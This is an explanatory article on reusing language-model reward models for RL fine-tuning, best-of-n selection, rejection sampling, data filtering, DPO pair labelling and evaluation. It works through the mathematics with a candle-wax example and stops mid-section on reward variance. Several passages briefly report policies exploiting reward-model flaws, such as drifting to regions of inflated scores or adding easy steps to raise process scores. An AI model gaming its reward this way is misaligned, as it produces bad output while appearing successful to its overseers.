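# Reusing reward models beyond reinforcement learning: selection, data generation, filtering, evaluation and benchmarks

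## What a reward model is and why it can be separated from the policy

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to track how good the response is. Developers train reward models on human or machine judgements about which of two responses is better. They first needed these models for reinforcement learning, in which a system produces outputs, receives a score for each and shifts towards outputs that score well. The system that produces the outputs is called the *policy*. For a language model, the policy is its probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model's scores to train the policy, and it was central to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and to many chat assistants since.

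A trained reward model is still usable after the reinforcement learning run ends. Developers also use it to pick the best of several answers, to generate and filter training data, and to grade other models. How well one model can do all these jobs depends on what it learned, so this section describes its training first.

### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model is trained on *preference pairs*, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. An older model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check. GPT-4's answer was marked as better, but the pair doesn't record how much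 better it was or why.

Getting from verdicts to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Each item $i$ has a strength $p_i > 0$, and it beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, substitutes $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any real number, which is what a neural network naturally outputs. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ this gives

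$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose two responses score 2.0 and 1.2. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8) = 1/(1+0.449) \approx 0.69$, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers the first response is 69%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

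Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. For a pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

In the example, the loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$ if the annotator preferred the first response and $-\log 0.31 \approx 1.17$ if the annotator preferred the second. The size of the correction to the score gap is one minus the probability that the network gave to the actual verdict, so it is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. The training task is ordinary binary classification. The network is usually a language model whose output layer the developer has replaced with a single linear layer. That layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the response (4,096 numbers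 in LLaMA 7B) into one number.

The formula contains only the difference between two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 101.2 would fit the data exactly as well as 2.0 and 1.2, and Liu and colleagues conclude that one should either normalize the scores or read them only through the rankings they produce. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the arbitrary constant can even differ from one prompt to the next without changing the loss. This is harmless for someone picking the best of several answers to one question. It is less obviously harmless for someone who keeps every response in a large dataset that scores above some fixed threshold, because that compares scores across prompts, and no preference pair ever tested such a comparison. (The network shares its parameters across prompts, so its scores will probably line up to some degree. The loss doesn't guarantee it.)

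### Learning the score, then using it

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues deliberately separated the reward model from the policy. They split the problem of getting a system to do what its user wants into learning what to achieve and learning how to achieve it. They assumed that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. The advantages they listed include that the user doesn't have to give feedback on every action, and that a developer can investigate whether a failure lies in the reward model or in the policy. A developer can also reuse the same setup with a more capable agent.

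In that design, though, both processes ran at once, so the user's feedback could correct the reward model as the agent's behaviour changed. The pipeline now standard for language models, as Liu and colleagues describe it, finishes the reward model first and then optimizes the policy against it. A finished reward model is much easier to reuse for another task, but nobody corrects it when it scores outputs unlike those it was trained on.

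This is why the second step normally includes a brake. The policy's training objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

that is, the average score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, draw responses from the new policy, take for each the logarithm of how many times more likely it is under the new policy than under the old, and average. Take a policy that gave two answers equal chances and now gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2 \approx 0.37$. Had nothing changed, it would be zero. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much each unit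 of movement costs. Without the penalty, the policy may drift into regions where the reward model is wrong and collect high scores for bad answers.

Picking the highest-scored of several answers does not change the policy, but it does change the distribution of answers that users see. KL divergence can measure this shift in the same units as the shift caused by reinforcement learning.

### Why the scorer is portable

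The reward model $r_\theta(x,y)$ takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a number. It does not need access to the weights or probabilities of whatever wrote the response, so it can score responses from the policy in training, a competitor's model or a person.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which built a benchmark for reward models, relied on being able to swap one reward model for another without changing the policy. One policy, the open model Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 candidate responses to each prompt from a range of tests, and 113 reward models each ranked those candidates.

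Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. One can still score a response with the trained policy, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) gives this score as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. But computing it requires the probabilities that two language models, the trained policy and its reference, assign to the response. Pan and colleagues object that such a reward is entangled with the policy's own generation behavior, which may be poor.

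Some recent methods deliberately give up part of this separation. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that PRIME keeps updating its reward model on the policy's outputs during training, and that RL Tango trains a generator and a verifier together. A developer can still extract the reward model or verifier afterward, but training has adapted it to one policy.

Even a standalone scorer can be difficult to use in practice. Malik and colleagues limited their reinforcement learning experiments to reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model processes), because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. More importantly, the interface guarantees a score, but not that the score is reliable for a response from an unfamiliar source. Most of the dispute over reuse is about this reliability.

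### Kinds of scorer

The network described so far is a *scalar reward model*, which processes the text in one pass and outputs a single number with no explanation. Pan and colleagues consider the lack of explanation a drawback. They also note that adding a scoring layer to a network built to predict text can distort what the network had learned, making it perform worse on unfamiliar inputs.

A *generative reward model*, or LLM judge, is a language model that generates its verdict as text. A developer can train one for the task or prompt an existing model to compare two answers, explain the choice and finish with A, B or a tie. Because the output is text, the judge can generate reasoning before its verdict, and a developer can sample several verdicts and take the majority. Lambert notes that prompted judges are cheaper to set up than trained reward models. They cost more to run because they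 generate an explanation token by token.

An outcome reward model grades a finished answer, while a *process reward model* grades the intermediate steps, which lets it catch a correct answer that rests on bad reasoning. Either kind can be scalar or generative. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes generative versions of both. The outcome version receives a problem and a solution and answers yes or no. The process version marks each step correct or incorrect before giving a final yes or no, and a longer variant writes a rationale before each mark. Process reward models apply to fewer tasks, because some outputs, such as a condolence letter, have no steps to mark.

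Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, distinguishes learned judges from rule-based checkers, which are programs such as a unit test that runs a piece of code or an exact match against a known answer. These checkers aren't trained on preference data. They give the same result every time and need almost no compute, but they work only where someone can write down what counts as correct.

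Even there, a strict checker can be too literal. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives an example in which one rejected the correct answer $f(x) = 2x$ because the solver had put it in a box to mark it as the final result. OpenAI's o3 model, used as the judge, accepted the answer. The judge was more flexible but somewhat less reliable, since it also gave credit for an incomplete set of solutions.

Developers combine these tools. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a language model's technical report, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and model-based verifiers for science and mathematics. In a test over 450 training steps, the model-based verifiers beat a standard rule-based mathematics checker by 2.0% on average. For tasks with no checkable answer, the developers used a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference response, and they converted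 its confidence into a Bradley-Terry win rate. So a judge that reasons in text can still produce the single number that reinforcement learning needs, although this one takes the reference as a third input.

### What reuse saves

*Amortization* means spreading the one-time cost of building something over many uses. Let $F$ be the fixed cost of building a scorer, $N$ the number of responses it scores over its lifetime, for whatever purpose, and $c$ the computing cost of one scoring call. The average cost per scored response is then

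$$\frac{F}{N} + c.$$

Suppose a scalar reward model costs 10,000 units to build and 1 unit per call, while a prompted LLM judge costs nothing to build and 11 units per call. For 100 responses, the reward model costs 101 units per response, including the build cost, compared with 11 for the judge. The two break even at 1,000 responses. At 100,000, the reward model costs 1.10 units per response, while the judge still costs 11. Using the reward model for another purpose increases the number of responses $N$ without increasing the build cost $F$.

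That holds only if the same trained network works for the new purpose. If the developer has to retrain it for each job or each new policy, $F$ recurs every time and reuse saves little. The formula also leaves out errors. A reward model that overrates long answers will do so in every use, and making more calls because they take little compute only spreads the error further. In *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of learning from rewards, Wu (2025) argues that developers can reuse a trained reward model across tasks, whereas signals taken directly from rules or preference data are usually tied to one task. Wu gives no figures for this, and warns in the same passage that trained reward models are prone to overfitting and bias.

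*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes assistance games as an alternative to RLHF. In an assistance game, a human and an assistant act in a shared environment and share a reward that only the human knows at the start. The solution is a single policy that infers the goal from the human's behaviour while acting on it, which raises the question of whether anything like a reward model remains for other uses.

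Several kinds of evidence show how well reuse works, and some are stronger than others. Under its assumptions, a proof can show that a scorer good enough for one use or policy may fail for another. Developers' training reports show that a company used a reward model for a given purpose in a real system, but they often omit the comparison run that would show whether it helped. Benchmark studies score the same set of responses with many reward models and can check whether a high rank goes with good results elsewhere, but a correlation across models doesn't explain why a particular one fails. To find out why, researchers have to change the scorer or the policy while holding the rest fixed. They tend to do this with small models because each condition requires training a policy again.

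## Five uses of one reward model, step by step

Suppose a user asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth, and the policy generates four responses. Response A explains how to harden the wax with ice, scrape it off and iron the residue into paper. B gives only the first two steps. C recommends a dry cleaner, and D recommends a hot wash, which would spread the wax. A reward model scores them 2.0, 1.2, 0.1 and −0.5. With these scores, a developer can train the policy, pick an answer for the user, build a training set or compare the policy with another model. These uses differ in how much of the score information they keep, and in when and how often the reward model has to run.

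To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the policy gives only these four responses to this prompt, each with a probability of 25%.

### RL fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes $J(\pi)$, the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

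The formula multiplies each response's old probability by an exponential of its score, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the results add up to one. With $\beta = 1$, A rises from 25% to 59% and B to 27%, while C falls to 9% and D to 5%. The average score rises from 0.7 to 1.5, with a KL divergence of 0.36. Halving $\beta$ raises A to 81% and the average score to 1.8, but more than doubles the divergence, to 0.82. Adding 100 to all four scores would leave the probabilities unchanged, because the exponentials and $Z(x)$ would grow by the same factor.

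For a real language model, nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible response. Training instead approaches the solution in small steps. In each step, the policy writes a group of responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the group mean, here 0.7. The resulting differences, called *advantages*, are +1.3 for A, +0.5 for B, −0.6 for C and −1.2 for D. The update makes the tokens of A and B more likely and those of C and D less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. B has a positive advantage because it scores above the policy's current average, even though it isn't a very good answer. Once the policy's average rises to 1.4, the same response with the same score has an advantage of −0.2, and training starts to make it less likely.

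Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training models to reason, also divides by the spread of the group. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, write the advantage of response $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n) + \delta},$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.97, so the advantages barely move, to +1.34, +0.52, −0.62 and −1.24. But they would come out almost the same if the scores had been 0.20, 0.12, 0.01 and −0.05. Dividing by the spread turns a reward model's near-indifference into a full-sized training signal.

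The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, the value function, to estimate the score the policy can expect, and uses that estimate instead of the group mean. The second network adds to the memory and computation a run needs. Both algorithms limit how far one batch can move the policy. With the usual limit of 0.2, if a response has a positive advantage, raising a token's probability beyond 1.2 times what it was when the policy wrote the response doesn't improve the objective any further. The KL penalty is either deducted from each score or added to the loss as a separate term.

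The reward model runs inside the training loop, once for every response. A developer cannot compute the scores in advance, because the responses come from a policy that changes with each update. With 10,000 prompts and four responses to each, one pass through the prompts takes 40,000 scoring calls.

Ye and colleagues compare the compute used in training runs by adding up generation, scoring and three times the training volume, since training on a text takes roughly three times the arithmetic of processing it. If the reward model is as large as the policy, the four responses take 4 units of compute to generate, 4 to score and 12 to train on, or 20 in total. Generation takes up a larger share of elapsed time than of compute, because the policy writes one token after another. The trained policy has new weights and answers each later user with a single generation and no scoring call.

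### Best-of-n sampling

A developer who doesn't want to touch the weights can put the reward model between the policy and the user. For each query the policy writes $n$ responses, and the system returns

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,n\}} r(x, y_i).$$

Here the user gets A. The selection depends only on the order of the scores, so scores of 200, 12, 1 and 0 would lead to the same answer, but they would produce very different advantages in reinforcement learning.

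Every query now requires $n$ generations and $n$ scoring calls, for as long as the service runs. At $n = 4$, that is 8 units of computation per query, compared with 1 for a plain answer, and a million queries require four million scoring calls. The system can generate the responses in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. When someone switches off the reward model, the improvement disappears, leaving only any logs of scored responses that the developer kept.

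Because the draws are random, four draws may contain A twice, or not at all. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the probability that the procedure returns a given response $y$ as

$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n,$$

where $F(y)$ is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. For A this is $1 - 0.75^4$, or 68%. B comes back 25% of the time, C 6% and D 0.4%. The KL divergence between this distribution and the policy's own is 0.59.

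Researchers long computed this divergence with a simple formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and treated it as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

At $n = 4$ the bound is 0.64 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), slightly above the true 0.59. At $n = 16$ it is $2.77 - 0.94 \approx 1.84$, while the true value in the tablecloth example is 1.33. The bound keeps growing with $n$, but the true value can never exceed $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, because the procedure returns A almost every time when $n$ is large.

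The formula's error is small for long answers. If no single response has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is below 0.0005 when $n = 16$ and $\delta$ is one in a million. For a question such as the capital of France, the model repeats the same few answers, and the formula was clearly too high by the time $n$ reached about 20. Published curves that use this formula to plot quality against KL divergence therefore make best-of-n look slightly worse than it is.

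The same work shows that the win rate of best-of-n against a single answer from the same policy is at most $n/(n+1)$. Of $n+1$ responses drawn from the policy, one goes to the plain policy and the other $n$ to best-of-n. Each response is equally likely to score highest, so the plain policy wins about one time in $n+1$, and ties only reduce best-of-n's lead. The ceiling is 80% at $n = 4$, 94% at $n = 16$ and 97% at $n = 32$, so going from 16 responses to 32 doubles the sampling but raises the ceiling by only three points. These win rates use the reward model's scores. A person comparing the same answers may well count fewer wins for best-of-n, particularly at large $n$, where selection increasingly picks responses that the reward model overrates.

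A system can use less computation by drawing responses one at a time and returning the first whose score clears a threshold. With a threshold of 1.0, half of the tablecloth responses pass, so the system needs two draws on average. Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n achieves a higher win rate for the same KL divergence, but that drawing until a threshold is met raises the score more for a given amount of computation. However, the threshold has to suit every prompt, since a threshold of 2.5 would make the loop run forever on the tablecloth prompt.

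### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling uses the reward model to select responses during training, rather than at every query as best-of-n does, so that the policy learns to write the kind of response that selection would have picked. Lambert divides the method into four stages. The developer chooses prompts and a reward model, has the current policy write several responses per prompt, scores them all, and fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring ones. The fine-tuning is ordinary supervised training with the loss $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ on each kept response, as if a person had written it. The developer can then repeat the process with the new policy.

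On the tablecloth prompt, the method keeps A and discards the other three responses, including B, which had a positive advantage under reinforcement learning. The loss has no term that pushes D's probability down, so it falls only because A's rises. But the procedure is simple, because generation, scoring and training can run as three separate jobs, and the reward model isn't needed during training. In the units used above, generating the four responses takes 4, scoring them takes 4 and training on A takes 3, for a total of 11, compared with 20 for reinforcement learning.

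Repeating the loop compounds the effect of selection. Suppose that fine-tuning works perfectly, so that after one round the policy follows the best-of-4 distribution and returns A 68% of the time, B 25%, C 6% and D 0.4%. A second round picks the best of four draws from this improved policy. Raising $F(y)^4$ to the fourth power gives $F(y)^{16}$, so the policy now returns A 99% of the time, the same as best-of-16, but the two rounds took eight generations per training prompt instead of sixteen. In practice the gain is smaller, because fine-tuning imitates the selected answers imperfectly and the policy is later used on new prompts. The effect still compounds, and so does the effect of any errors in the reward model.

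The developer also has to decide how to select responses across prompts. Suppose a second prompt asks how to boil an egg, its four responses score 3.1, 2.6, 2.2 and 1.9, and there is room for two training examples. Keeping the top response per prompt selects the tablecloth response that scored 2.0 and the egg response that scored 3.1. Keeping the top two overall selects the egg responses that scored 3.1 and 2.6, which leaves the tablecloth prompt out of the training set. Lambert warns that the second rule can favour easy prompts.

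The arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores causes a deeper problem. Subtracting 2 from every egg score gives 1.1, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1. The gaps between egg responses don't change, so the new scores fit the preference data exactly as well as the old ones. But the top two overall are now the 2.0 and the 1.2, both about candle wax, and no egg response is selected. Selecting per prompt gives the same result with either set of scores, but it keeps one response even when all of them are bad, which is why a developer might want the overall ranking.

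Lambert describes 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt as typical, sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to 1.0 so that they differ. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) trains a model to suggest queries to users of a conversational system, and generates 50 candidates per context. The reward model ranks them, a deduplication step keeps the higher-scored copy, and the top three go into fine-tuning. Keeping several is reasonable where the product has to display different suggestions, though it lowers the average score of the training set.

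A round of rejection sampling with 10,000 prompts and 16 responses each takes 160,000 generations and as many scoring calls. Best-of-16 on a million user queries takes 16 million of each. After rejection sampling, the developer has an updated policy that needs no reward model at serving time, and a scored dataset that can train other models.

### Filtering data and labelling pairs

The reward model can also filter existing responses. A developer with a million stored responses scores each one once and discards those below a threshold. This takes a million scoring calls and no generation. A threshold of 1.0 keeps A and B and discards C and D. The policy's weights don't change until someone trains the policy on the remaining responses.

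A fixed threshold compares scores across prompts, so the egg problem applies here too. Some evidence suggests that real reward models' scores are more comparable across prompts than the loss requires. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) had each of five language models write 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts and averaged the scores. They then fitted a linear model to predict the average from a numerical summary of the prompt alone. On prompts held back from the fitting, it explained 46–59% of the variance for one reward model and 22–44% for another. If the constants had been arbitrary from prompt to prompt, it would have explained little or none.

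That finding shows that the scores are predictable, but not that they are on the same scale across categories. A reward model that gave every mathematics response two points less would be just as easy to predict, and a single threshold would still strip the dataset of mathematics. The third reward model in the study gives some reason to worry about this. Its average scores were predictable over the whole dataset, but within mathematics the prediction was nearly useless for four of the five language models, because the scores fell in a narrow range. A developer can avoid the problem by ranking responses within each prompt, or at least by setting a separate threshold for each category.

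Filtering can also happen during a reinforcement learning run. Ye and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with known answers, using a rule-based checker to supply the reward. The checker accepts correct answers even when the reasoning is bad. When Claude audited 2,000 samples from one base model, it found flawed reasoning in 26% of the solutions with correct answers. So the researchers generated more solutions than they needed, scored every step with a process reward model, and ranked the correct solutions by their average step score. They trained the policy on the top-ranked solutions and a matching number of incorrect ones.

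They also tried adding the process scores to the checker's reward. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the checker alone gave an average accuracy of 37.2% on five benchmarks. Adding the process scores lowered this to 35.3%, while filtering with the same scores raised it to 40.2%. For the Llama 3.2 3B model, the figures in the same order were 23.6%, 15.7% and 25.4%. When the process scores were part of the reward, solutions grew long and repetitive because the policy could raise its average step score by adding easy steps.

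The filter is imprecise. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% expected from dropping half at random. Filtering also takes extra compute, because the policy generates solutions that are never used in training, but it still came out almost two points ahead in a comparison at equal compute. A reward model that is too unreliable to optimize directly can evidently still be useful for filtering training data.

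The most common form of labelling builds preference pairs for DPO, whose derivation starts from the exact solution of the reinforcement learning objective. Solving that equation for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The unknown $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model only the difference between two scores matters, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the policy and its reference assign to the two responses, and DPO trains the policy on it directly:

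$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

Here A is the chosen response $y_c$ and D is the rejected response $y_r$. At the start, the policy equals its reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of D, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the bracket is 0.69, $\sigma$ of it is two thirds, and the loss falls to 0.41. Training involves no sampling or scoring.

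DPO can use pairs that people have labelled, but a reward model can label fresh responses from the policy without waiting for annotators. It labels all the pairs before DPO begins. Each pair records which response won but not by how much, so the loss for A against D has the same form as for A against B. The label for A against D is more trustworthy, however, because by the Bradley-Terry formula a judge would prefer A to D with a probability of 92%, and A to B with a probability of only 69%.

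The usual recipe therefore takes the highest scored response as chosen and the lowest as rejected. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of language models, describes nearly the same procedure as the tablecloth example, with four responses per prompt and the language model gpt-oss-120b as the judge that scores them. The researchers also excluded any pair in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other, so that the policy wouldn't simply learn to write longer or shorter answers. In *BEACON* (2025), the policy wrote 16 responses per prompt, and the researchers dropped prompts for which a reward model scored all 16 the same. They also tested a version that decides after each response whether another is worth generating, and it tended to need fewer responses in later rounds of training.

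In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) raised the number of responses sampled per prompt from 5 to as many as 200 and found that policies trained on pairs of the highest and lowest scored responses stagnated or got worse. To find out why, they picked seven points in each prompt's score distribution (the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations above and below it) and trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings, for four starting models.

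The best rejected response was usually the one about two standard deviations below the mean reward, not the lowest-scoring one. Pairing it with a response two standard deviations above the mean gave one 8-billion-parameter model a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark. That was about three points better than pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Pairs with a small gap did badly, with a win rate of 34.6% for responses one and two standard deviations above the mean. Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses produced the lowest loss, which Xiao and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting, because such pairs are too easy to tell apart to teach the policy much.

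Their practical recipe draws the chosen response from all the samples and uses the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected one. For normally distributed scores, the lowest of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so this is a rough substitute for two. With only four responses there is no conflict, because D scores −0.5, which is above the tablecloth cutoff of −1.2, two standard deviations below the mean.

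To make pairs from fresh samples, the policy generates $n$ responses per prompt and the reward model scores each once. Generating and scoring four responses takes 8 units of compute, and training on two of them adds 6, not counting the reference model's passes. The developer keeps both the new policy and the pairs. Other policies can train on the pairs, although the responses will no longer be typical of what those policies generate.

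### Comparing two models

For evaluation, two models answer the same prompts and one reward model scores all the answers. With 200 prompts and one response from each model, this takes 400 scoring calls. No weights change, and the result is an average score for each model or a win rate. Using the same prompts matters because any constant the reward model adds to all scores for a prompt affects both models equally and cancels when their scores are subtracted.

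The two summaries can rank models differently. If a rival model's four answers about the tablecloth score 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.0, its mean is 0.75, above the first policy's 0.70. But when each of the first policy's answers is compared with each of the rival's, A and B beat all four, C beats only the 0.0, and D beats none, so the first policy wins 9 of 16 comparisons, or 56%. The rival is therefore better by mean score but worse by win rate. Its answers are more even, while the first policy is often very good and sometimes harmful. Which one a developer should prefer depends on the consequences of a bad answer, which neither number measures.

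Some reports don't count wins at all. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) compares models before and after PPO on 200 held-out prompts and computes the win rate from the means and standard deviations as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is right if the scores are normally distributed. On the tablecloth scores it gives the rival 52%, against a true count of 44%. Such a formula always puts the model with the higher mean above 50%, so it cannot serve as a check on the mean. The researchers do take care over the scale of the scores: they compare absolute scores only within one configuration, and use a shared reward model to compare different models.

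Hasanaliyev and colleagues prove a weaker link that doesn't require normal distributions. If both models' scores are concentrated around their means, with a spread governed by $\sigma$, the model with the higher mean wins with probability at least $1 - e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the means. This bound exceeds 50% only when $\Delta$ is greater than about $1.7\sigma$, so it isn't useful for two models of similar quality, and a developer should count the wins instead.

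### Guided decoding, routing and a comparison

A reward model can also guide the policy while it is still writing. Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, used scores on unfinished responses to decide which drafts to continue, without changing any weights, and improved three models by up to 54.9% on a coding benchmark and 8.8% on a mathematics benchmark. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) points out that a draft cut off in the middle of a word can score below a worse one that happens to end cleanly. For routing, which sends each prompt to one of several models, Hasanaliyev and colleagues use their linear predictors to choose the model with the highest predicted score after a deduction for its running cost. The reward model runs only while they collect data for the predictors, so serving a query takes one generation and no scoring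 call.

In the table, $n$ is the number of responses per prompt.

| Use | When the reward model runs | Scoring calls | Do the policy's weights change? | What is left afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RL fine-tuning | During training | $n$ per prompt, on every pass | Yes | A new policy |
| Best-of-n sampling | During serving | $n$ per user query, indefinitely | No | Nothing, unless someone keeps the logs |
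| Rejection sampling | During data preparation | $n$ per training prompt, in every round | Yes, by supervised fine-tuning | A new policy and a scored dataset |
| Filtering and labelling | Usually during data preparation | One per stored response, or $n$ per prompt for new pairs | Only when someone trains on the data | A smaller dataset or a set of preference pairs |
| Automated evaluation | After training, or between versions | One per response from each model | No | Mean scores or a win rate |

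## Theory: when one reward model can serve several uses and policies

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores for responses to one prompt. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between those scores, and filtering with a fixed threshold requires scores for different prompts to be on the same scale. Preference data carry information about the order and the gaps but not about the common scale, so uses such as threshold filtering depend on an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

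### Shifting and rescaling the scores

In the egg example, subtracting 2 from every score for one prompt left the fit to the preference data unchanged. More pairs wouldn't remove this freedom to shift the scores. Liu and colleagues explain why for a score that is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response. Training is then a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as whether it is about mathematics, has a difference of zero in every pair, so its weight can take any value without changing the fit.

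This ambiguity doesn't affect uses that rely only on score differences within a prompt. Adding 3 to the tablecloth scores gives 5.0 for A, 4.2 for B, 3.1 for C and 2.5 for D. Best-of-n still returns the same response from any set of draws. Rejection sampling within the prompt still keeps A, and the usual recipe for DPO still pairs A with D. The advantages in reinforcement learning and the comparison with the rival model don't change either.

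The filter with a threshold of 1.0 used to discard C and D, but now it keeps all four responses, including the hot wash that spreads the wax. A system that draws responses until one clears the threshold would accept the first one it drew.

A developer can fix the constant by convention, for example with a small penalty during training that pulls the average of the two scores in each pair towards zero. But this doesn't make scores comparable across prompts in the way filtering requires, because the scores for a pair of excellent answers and for a pair of terrible ones would both average near zero.

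The preference data do, however, constrain the scale of the scores. Doubling the tablecloth scores would raise the predicted chance that a judge prefers A to B from 69% to 83%, which would change the loss. Still, two reward models that rank responses identically can have very different scales, and swapping one for the other then changes the scale of the training signal.

Multiplying the scores by a positive constant $c$ does not affect selection within a prompt, but it does affect reinforcement learning, because it changes the best policy in the same way as dividing the KL coefficient $\beta$ by $c$. With $\beta = 1$, doubling the scores raises A's final probability from 59% to 81%, just as halving $\beta$ did, and halving the scores lowers it to 43%.

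Normalization can fix this by dividing each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over a large sample of prompts and responses, so that one setting of $\beta$ can serve several reward models. GRPO also divides by the spread within each prompt's group of responses. Neither method can correct uneven gaps between scores. Suppose a reward model scores the four responses 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and −9.0. The order is unchanged, so best-of-n works as before, but GRPO's advantages become +0.60, +0.58, +0.56 and −1.73. Training would steer the policy away from the hot wash but hardly distinguish the full instructions from the advice to find a dry cleaner.

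### Accuracy, variance and the speed of learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study what reinforcement learning requires beyond a correct order. They assume that a true reward $g(x,y)$ exists and ask how long training on a reward model $r$ takes to raise its average by a given amount. Their *accuracy* is the share of response pairs that $r$ and $g$ put in the same order:

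$$\mathrm{acc}(r) = \Pr\big[\operatorname{sign}(r(x,y) - r(x,y')) = \operatorname{sign}(g(x,y) - g(x,y'))\big].$$

The pairs can come from the policy in training (on-policy) or from somewhere else (off-policy), and the two figures can differ a lot. *Reward variance* measures how far apart the reward model places the responses that a policy $\pi$ is likely to give:

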